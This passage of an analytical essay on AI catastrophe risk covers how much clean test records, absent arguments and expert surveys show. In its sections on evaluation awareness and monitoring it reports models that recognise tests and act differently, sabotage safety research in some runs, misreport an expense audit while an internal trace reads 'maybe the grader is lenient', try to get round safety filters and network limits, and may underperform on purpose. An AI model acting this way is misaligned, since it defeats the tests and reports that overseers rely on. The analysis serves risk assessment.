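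Another critic, Rory Svarc, defends alignment by pointing to countries, which often clash without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries hold back partly because their rivals could hurt them, and people may not be able to threaten far more capable AI in the same way. They add that they need instrumental convergence to lower the chance of alignment by only a few percentage points. If so, refuting instrumental convergence entirely would raise that chance by only those few points.

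Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that unrest over rapid automation could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of worker unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, although New Jersey still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest in one country would stop development in another.

Kate Vredenburgh points out that some risks build up so slowly that no single year of AI development causes alarm. This is a particular problem for anyone relying on null results. If a risk grew by half a percentage point a year, an annual review that looked for jumps of a full point would find nothing for 40 years, even though the risk would have grown by 20 points in that time.

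### "Nobody has given a good argument"

Even if nobody has given a good argument that advanced AI is dangerous, as people who doubt the danger often say, that is not by itself evidence that it is safe. Before 1610, nobody had good evidence that Jupiter had moons, but this was no reason to think it had none, because nobody had looked for them through a telescope. Once astronomers had good telescopes, failing to find any moons would have been strong evidence that there were none.

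How much evidence a failed search provides depends on who looked, how hard they looked, and whether they could have found anything. If hardly anyone has looked, the lack of a good argument for catastrophe is little reason to think it unlikely, and a person who thinks it unlikely should say that it seemed so from the start. If a claim's best-known proponents write a book about it and informed readers find no good argument there, that is some evidence against the claim.

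How strong this evidence is depends on the claim. If it were obvious that superintelligence would kill everyone, a good argument for this should be easy to give. Suppose there would be a 95% chance of a good argument if the claim were true and, as before, a 20% chance of a convincing but mistaken one if it were false. Failure to produce a convincing argument would then lower the claim's probability from 20% to about 1.5%. But it might be true that superintelligence would kill everyone and still be hard to show, as the existence of Jupiter's moons once was. The failure is then much stronger evidence against the danger being obvious than against the danger itself.

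Nobody has given a good argument that superintelligence built with present methods would be safe. By the same reasoning, this is evidence of danger only to the extent that researchers would probably have found such an argument if one existed. Some people treat it as strong evidence. Nielsen describes a kind of hubris in pessimism, in which people confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. He recalls the fear of overpopulation in the 1970s and 1980s, which faded because of urbanisation, birth control and better food production.

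### Demonstrations that nobody publishes

Some arguments for danger may be missing because they are too dangerous to make. Nielsen's example is working instructions for building an antimatter bomb easily and cheaply, which would be very convincing but could cause the catastrophe. He thinks people should avoid such arguments entirely. When an AI investor complained that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things would go wrong, Nielsen sympathised, but wrote that this "vagueness is something to celebrate and preserve".

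This is a reason to expect the best demonstrations to be missing from public debate, because people either keep them secret or never work them out. It is not evidence that anyone has one, and Nielsen doesn't claim to know of any. He says the obstacle would exist whether the worries were well founded or "total baloney".

Suppose that in the first example anyone who found a convincing argument, sound or mistaken, would publish it only half the time. A sound argument would then become public 35% of the time if the danger were real, and a mistaken one 10% of the time if it weren't. Public silence would lower the probability of danger from 20% to about 15%, instead of to 8.6%. The silence is less reassuring when people may be withholding arguments, but it is still slight evidence against the danger. It could be evidence for the danger only if people hid sound arguments much more often than mistaken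 ones. Without that condition, anyone could defend any claim by saying that its best evidence was too dangerous to share.

Nielsen's point also applies more strongly to a demonstration that a model can design a new pathogen, which there is reason to keep secret, than to an argument that training tends to produce bad goals. Such an argument doesn't tell anyone how to build a weapon, so secrecy is a poor explanation for its absence.

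He also notes that a strong enough argument for danger may lead people to prevent the catastrophe it predicts. The Montreal Protocol, for example, largely dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. Someone later reviewing failed predictions of disaster might count the ozone warning among them, although it was sound and people acted on it.

### How much a clean record can show

Tests that find nothing have one advantage over arguments that fail, which is that statisticians can sometimes put a number on what they show. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound, we look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

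(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. (This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely we thought the different rates were beforehand.)

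A bound of one in a million on the failure rate requires about three million trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the same bound requires about 4.7 million trials. At ten minutes each, three million trials would take 57 years one after another, but a developer could run a thousand copies of a model in parallel and finish in three weeks. It is much harder to make the trials independent and similar to the situations that matter, so the number of trials may not be the main obstacle for AI.

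Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit in which another AI model probes the system in about 3,200 simulated sessions. If none of those sessions showed a particular behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its rate of about 1 in 1,070. But Anthropic ran about 1,600 scenarios twice each. If both runs nearly always come out the same way, there are effectively only about 1,600 independent trials, and the bound is about 1 in 530. At that rate, an assistant with a million conversations a day could show the behaviour almost 1,900 times a day.

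That calculation also treats the 1,600 scenarios as a random sample of real use, which they aren't. Anthropic chose them to provoke bad behaviour, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower. The rate could also be much higher in an unusual situation that nobody included, such as a real chance to take control of a company's computers. Even three million runs would not bound the failure rate in a situation the scenarios left out.

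A clean record can also mislead if the risk is growing. In his post *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the absence of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the underlying rise in risk. Suppose there were 1,000 clean trials in each of the last three years, while the failure rate doubled every year. Pooling the trials as if the rate were constant gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Accounting for the doubling raises the bound to about 0.17% for this year and 0.34% for next year. The same record therefore becomes less informative about newer models.

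### When the system may be hiding something

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If it might not, we have to go back to the detection probability, the chance that a test would reveal a real danger. Suppose the chance that a model is misaligned is 10% and the test never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of misalignment to 1.1% if the detection probability is 90%, but only to 8.2% if it is 20%.

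Repeating a weak test helps if its misses are random. If five independent tests each detect 20% of misaligned models, five clean results would lower the chance that a model is misaligned from 10% to about 3.5%. But 80% of misaligned models might recognise every test and pass, while the other 20% would fail the first one. The first clean result would then lower the chance to 8.2%, and further clean results would not lower it any more.

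*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem of testing an AI for deception to the career of the cyclist Lance Armstrong. He won the Tour de France seven times while officials caught many of his competitors using banned drugs, and investigators established only years later that he had used them too. If a new training method leads to fewer observed cases of deception, the model may have become more honest, become better at deceiving people, or learned to work out when it would get caught. A model that has learned when it would get caught could still be useful if people audit enough of what it does.

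Volkswagen similarly built cars that turned on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. The essay suggests that regulators caught Volkswagen because they could test the cars on the road and understand the device used to cheat. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do if it had a real chance to overpower people, and the inside of a large model is much harder to understand than an engine's software.

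### How well models recognise tests

A language model can use its general knowledge to recognise that it is being tested, whereas an engine needs a special device to detect a laboratory test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises several measurements of it that were available by 2025. In one set of tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

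A team led by Joe Needham also asked nine leading models directly which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more like a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the best score was 0.95.

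Li and colleagues, from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), updated this method with newer tests. Their collection contains 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model answers up to five questions about each transcript, and its score is the share of answers that point to a test. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same questions, but a fixed set could lower a model's measured AUROC by as much as 0.08, so Li and colleagues picked the questions that worked best for each model.

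The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case, scored lowest. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

These figures may partly reflect how the transcripts were written. All the judge models tended to rate transcripts by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The examples of real use also came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

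Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked about it probably won't do so by itself. But this assumes that the model answers honestly. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately doing badly, as it could on any other test, and nobody has ruled this out.

AISI's tests of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, show that a model can recognise much more than it mentions. AISI, a British government body, checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent. In 9.8% of ordinary runs, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test. That fell to 2.8% in runs that continued a transcript in which it had already begun the sabotage. But when AISI asked it to tell real data from artificial copies, it was right 95% of the time. On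 the same questions, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.7 scored 72%.

Opus 5 continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 runs, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. With two failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 6.3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 0.4%. That is a very good result if the model behaves the same way in real use. AISI wrote that it "cannot be confident" of this, because models may be able to act on their awareness of a test without mentioning it.

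How much a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment depends on how often misaligned models recognise the test. Suppose a test would catch 90% of misaligned models that didn't recognise it, and those that did would always behave well. If misaligned models recognise the test 30% of the time, it catches 63% of them, and a clean result lowers a 10% chance of misalignment to about 4%. If they recognise it 95% of the time, it catches 4.5%, and the chance falls only to 9.6%. The recognition rate for Opus 5 could be between these two or outside them, because telling data apart when asked is easier than noticing a test in the middle of a task.

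Recognising a test is not by itself evidence of misalignment, since a well-aligned model could recognise it just as well. Believing that it is in a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. Some of the models that broke into real organisations in 2026 did so partly because they believed they were in a simulation. So a model that misbehaves in a test might have been more careful outside it.

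### What developers do about it

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. But in the audit of Opus 5, that model mentioned being tested less often than the models Anthropic compared it with, and Anthropic didn't know why. Fewer mentions could mean that the tests had become more realistic, that the model paid less attention to them, or that it suspected a test without mentioning it.

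To distinguish these possibilities, researchers try to find signs of awareness in a model's internal activity. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into short English descriptions. In one case, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would make it count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and mention the overlap. The tool's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total and no note about it.

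This is suggestive, but the tool's descriptions may be inaccurate. Anthropic also applied it mostly to an early version of the model and to transcripts that had already raised concerns, so the results don't show how common such cases are. An online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of awareness without mentioning it in 6.5% of its conversational turns, and showed such signs and mentioned it in only 0.3%. If those readings are right, counting mentions misses nearly all of the awareness.

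Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, as Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave somewhat worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspecting a trick may be part of how it recognises misuse, in real conversations as well as in tests. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. Suppression also had little effect on awareness that the model didn't mention, so the tests may still have missed some of the problem.

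Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI says that new methods for making its test environments realistic kept mentions of being tested low, but Opus 5 could still tell tests from real use when asked. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues tried this, replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like real use.

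Developers can avoid the problem of models recognising tests by monitoring them in real use. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 in internal use and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and a few attempts to gain improper access to a service. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 in every million. This is the closest equivalent to the Volkswagen road test, but it counts only what the monitors catch and can't show what a model would do with an opportunity it hasn't yet had.

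As with RobotCorp's code checks, researchers can find out how much monitors miss by planting a danger. In a set of 24 tasks called SHADE-Arena, they tell the model to carry out a harmful side task without arousing suspicion while it does its main job. When the monitor could see its reasoning, Opus 5 succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, moderately more often than earlier Opus models but much less often than Mythos Preview. Testers can estimate the probability of detection from such results if they separate the attempts the monitor caught from those where the model failed at the side task. But the estimate is reliable only if the model does its best to hide when told to, and a model that wanted to seem harmless would have a reason to get caught.

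## How much worry and how much certainty can be justified

A doctor who finds a lump may think the chance of cancer is anywhere from 2% to 20% and still order a biopsy, because any figure in that range justifies one. How worried people should be depends on what the stakes and probabilities warrant doing, but they can be certain only to the extent that the evidence narrows the range of probabilities. With advanced AI the range is wide, and people disagree about whether that is a reason to act or to wait.

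### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report concludes that a catastrophe has one chance in a billion of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound",

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw is 1%, the second term is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's own figure of one in a billion, which therefore adds almost nothing to the total. In Ord and colleagues' version, the risk given a flaw is one in a thousand, and the total is just over one in a million. An argument that a catastrophe is impossible also leaves some chance of it, because the argument may be flawed.

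A flaw rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction removes only serious mistakes that somebody notices, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can also use an inadequate theory, or apply a good theory through a bad model. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has only about a 97% chance of being good enough.

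The formula also applies to mathematical guarantees. If a proof bounds a system's risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a bridging assumption is false and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is about one in 2,000.

The same correction lowers estimates of near-certain doom. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 20%. The total is then 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 92%. For the total to stay above 99.9%, the chance of a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 890. It's hard to have that much confidence in any argument about systems nobody has built.

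The correction has much less effect on how worried we should be when the estimated risk is very high. Raising an estimate from one in a billion to one in 100,000 can turn a negligible risk into one worth spending money on, but lowering one from 99.99% to 92% still leaves an emergency. We also can't use the correction to decide whether the right figure is 2% or 40%, because it moves extreme estimates towards whatever we would believe without the argument, and people disagree about what that should be for AI.

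### What researchers estimate

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individuals' risk estimates second-hand, ranging from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20%. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If there were a 10% chance that those reasons were wrong, and the risk in that case were 5%, the total risk would be at least 0.5%, more than 50 times his figure.

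AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers, ran its latest large survey in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for what appears to be the same survey, so about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter put it at 25% or more.

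AI Impacts' 2023 survey and a 2022 forecasting tournament are useful mainly as history. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the survey's figures, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports the tournament's.

| When | Who answered | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | "Superforecasters", people trained in forecasting | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
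| 2022 (history) | AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3%, quartiles 0.25% and 12% |
| 2023 (history) | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |

The rise from 5% to 10% may reflect growing worry, but it may also come from the wording of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even the latest answers predate the July 2026 break-ins by a year and a half.

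Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts approached for the 2024 survey replied. If half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone approached could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the others think. The true share is probably not near either end, but the survey results don't exclude either extreme. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

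Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a public event at Harvard on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began.

Smaller and more recent groups are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought that people know too little to estimate it.

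Some insiders give high estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former staff of AI companies, Geoffrey Irving said about one half, and Neel Nanda said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade concedes that its sample isn't representative, since it approached people through its own contacts and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

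These figures don't measure how much action people want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could consistently hold that view with an estimate of 1%, or reject it with an estimate of 20%, depending on how much harm and good they think a slowdown would do.

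### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by appealing to past frequencies, to a theory or to personal judgement. Car insurers can use past frequencies because they have records of many similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impact frequency depends on size. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor call the probabilities forecasters give for AI extinction "feelings dressed up as numbers" because only personal judgement is left to support them.

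A good track record can't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But only a small share of events have probabilities below 1%, and her error on each is less than one percentage point, so showing with 95% confidence that she is the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and around a trillion under another. Someone could therefore forecast elections very well and enormously exaggerate rare catastrophes without anyone being able to tell from their record.

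They suspect that the actual estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although they argued for months and could earn money by persuading others.

This is a strong case against treating 10% as a measurement but a weaker one against restrictions, because unreliable estimates could be too low as well as too high. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised this objection to the essay's own prediction that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

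Defenders of forecasting add that officials must act on some view of the risk even if they never write it down, and that critics can examine a stated number more easily than a hidden assumption. Officials also don't need a precise figure if every plausible figure supports the same decision, as with the biopsy.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes also asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, a share he calls Belief. It rules out a star on only two sides, so up to four in six could have stars, a share he calls Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Unlike that single figure, the gap between 1/6 and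 4/6 shows how much is unknown.

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics gave AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a concerned group gave it 25%, a 250-fold difference. He splits each group's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance, which together add up to 1. The probability is then C/(C + N). If both groups had a C of 0.0005, an N of 0.4995 would give the sceptics' 0.1% and an N of 0.0015 would give the concerned group's 25%. The two groups would then agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for these values, so this is only a possibility, but it shows how a large gap between two probabilities can come from thin evidence on both sides.

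The method still relies on people's guesses, as Lohn acknowledges, and it adds choices about how to combine them. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe happening, a standard rule gives a combined Belief of 4.2%. The two extra questions help by making experts say which they mean.

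### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, a lot depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, arguing that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio puts it on people who want to be reassured. He thinks the basic case for danger is compelling, though not certain, and that the stakes are high enough that we need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. He says many of the reassuring arguments he has heard are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning.

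Part of this dispute is about whether restricting AI or building it needs to be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on restrictions, which burden developers and users. Bengio focuses on building the system, which lets a few companies take a risk that everyone bears. Both approaches have precedents, since a state has to justify banning a book and a company has to justify selling a new drug. But people treat drugs and books differently largely because drugs are more likely to injure someone, so choosing a rule for AI first requires some view of how dangerous AI is.

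The European Union has moved part of the burden of proof to developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must set out how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable, assess each model, and report to the EU's AI Office why they consider its remaining risks acceptable. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce these risks, whether or not they sign. A developer therefore has to make a case even if the AI Office hasn't shown that its model is dangerous. But developers still propose their own standards of acceptable risk, and Navaie complains that the AI Act and similar regimes put more emphasis on how organisations are run than on tests of the worst case.

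### When a precaution is worth its cost

Rules about the burden of proof treat all precautions alike, but a month of testing and a permanent ban need very different amounts of support. A more useful rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe

Suppose that a company could have outsiders test a model for a month before release, at a cost of $500 million in fees and delayed sales. A catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and the testing would prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the chance of one without testing is p, the test is worth its cost when

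$500 million < p/2 × $10 trillion

which means when p is above 0.01%. Two people who put p at 0.1% and 10% disagree a hundredfold, but both should want the test. Somebody who puts it at 0.001% should not. Nobody needs to know p precisely unless it is close to the threshold.

The p in this rule is the risk from one release, which is much smaller than the risks in the surveys. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 500 releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.02%, which is enough to justify the test. The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, spread the same way, would give each release a risk of less than 0.001%. That would justify the test only if we counted extinction as a much greater loss than $10 trillion.

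When deciding whether to take a precaution, the relevant risk is the risk without it. A forecast may be low because the forecaster expects governments to act, in which case it isn't a reason for them not to. Similarly, an asteroid heading for Earth might have little chance of hitting us because we would probably divert it, but we would still need to divert it.

Bengio's case for precaution relies on a similar comparison. Even if faster progress in AI could soon double people's lifespans, he argues, the gamble would not be worth much if it also risked everyone's death, and it may be better to cure cancer a bit later. The comparison has to include the people who would die of cancer during the delay. But waiting for clear evidence is also risky, because lawmakers need years or decades to write laws and treaties, and nobody knows when the dangerous systems will arrive.

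He also explains why companies might take too few precautions even if everyone acts rationally. Suppose the company in the example could lose at most $1 trillion, its total value. For its shareholders, the test is worth paying for only if p is above 0.1%. If p is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the test is worth its cost to the world but not to the company.

### Going ahead under uncertainty

Tyler Cowen also starts from our ignorance about what AI will bring, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that people were right on balance to go ahead with fire. He regards existential risk from AI as one distant possibility among many, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

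Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls this argument the safe uncertainty fallacy and looks for a better version of it. A better version might appeal to the record of new inventions, since none of the hundred or so major ones since the start of farming has killed everyone. But he adds that more intelligent species replaced their predecessors about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a very different base rate. The record of inventions would also look clean however dangerous they were, because nobody would be left to count one that killed everyone.

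Alexander argues that the many other possible futures don't make extinction unlikely. If a hundred-mile-long alien ship approached the Earth, thinking of 99 other reasons for its visit wouldn't make an attack unlikely. He also argues that giving a danger zero probability because nobody has proved it is as mistaken as ruling out Jupiter's moons before anyone had a telescope.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance is no better. He says we should give a statement we know nothing about a probability of 50%. But "AI will kill everyone through misuse", "AI will kill everyone through misalignment" and "AI will not kill everyone" can't each have a 50% chance, since at most one can be true. He therefore needs other reasons for his 33% estimate of extinction, as he accepts.

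Cowen's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, is that new technologies have brought enormous benefits that people would have given up by delaying them. Under the threshold rule, those lost benefits count against delay, and they are a good reason to reject a long ban if the risk is small. But a prehistoric fire that spread out of control could kill only the people nearby, so humanity could survive its mistakes and learn from them. If an AI catastrophe could be global and permanent, our experience with fire is little help in deciding whether to run that risk.

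### The risks of precaution

A precaution can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If careful companies pause, for example, a careless one may build the dangerous system first. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from the careful companies by one percentage point but raises the risk from the careless one by two. The pause then does more harm than good, however bad a catastrophe would be. The rule therefore has to use the overall change in probability, and people who call for a pause have to estimate both effects.

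Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against arguments like Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as an infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, then any precaution that makes it even slightly less likely is justified, whatever harm the precaution does. But a pause in AI development has a tiny chance of preventing extinction and a tiny chance of causing it, for instance by delaying a defence against a pandemic. With an infinite loss on both sides, the argument supports pausing and not pausing equally well.

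To avoid this, people have to treat the loss as finite and give some reason to think the precaution would lower the risk overall. Showing that a catastrophe is plausible isn't enough. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy, but Plausibility is high for almost anything we know little about, including a disaster caused by a pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. The reader who objected to their prediction adds that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Better protection for power grids, for example, meets both conditions because it is useful against ordinary hackers as well as AI agents. Policies that make sense only if the risk is high, such as a permanent ban, or only if it is very low, such as releasing every new model without tests, need much stronger evidence that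 the risk is at that level.

### Do the field's own standards support its confidence?

If a field rarely checks its arguments, the chance that any one of them is flawed stays high, so its extreme conclusions deserve less trust. In a July 2026 paper on epistemic norms, Navaie proposes eight rules for AI safety research, including registering hypotheses in advance, reporting null results, and commissioning at least one hostile replication of every major safety claim. Following these rules would make safety claims easier to check, though it would not certify that any system is safe.

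Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study of current practice. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. Four reported on worst cases or adversarial tests, and all four came from areas where that is the subject of the research. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

None of the ten papers had independent verification, but a sample that small can't show that the whole field lacks it. The 95% interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. If the true share were 10%, a sample of ten would contain no such paper about 35% of the time. Navaie also coded all the papers himself, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The full study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is still in progress. The measure probably undercounts verification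 as well, since a new paper can't cite a replication published later.

Navaie concludes from ten papers that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. If those papers are typical, this is reasonable for verification that papers themselves report, but by his own standard the finding is provisional until somebody else repeats it. Outside checks do exist, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the review of DeepMind's safety case. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found serious gaps in it, even though it came from one of the leading companies, which suggests that the flaw rate for unchecked arguments is well above one in a thousand.

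Suppose an argument about AI risk has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if the argument were flawed. An argument for safety then can't support a total risk below 0.5%, however low the risk it arrives at, and an argument for doom can't support one above 95.5%. If an independent reviewer who would catch 80% of flaws finds none, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1%, and the limits move to about 0.1% and 99%. A reviewer who shares the author's mistaken assumptions would miss many more flaws, so their approval would hardly move the limits.
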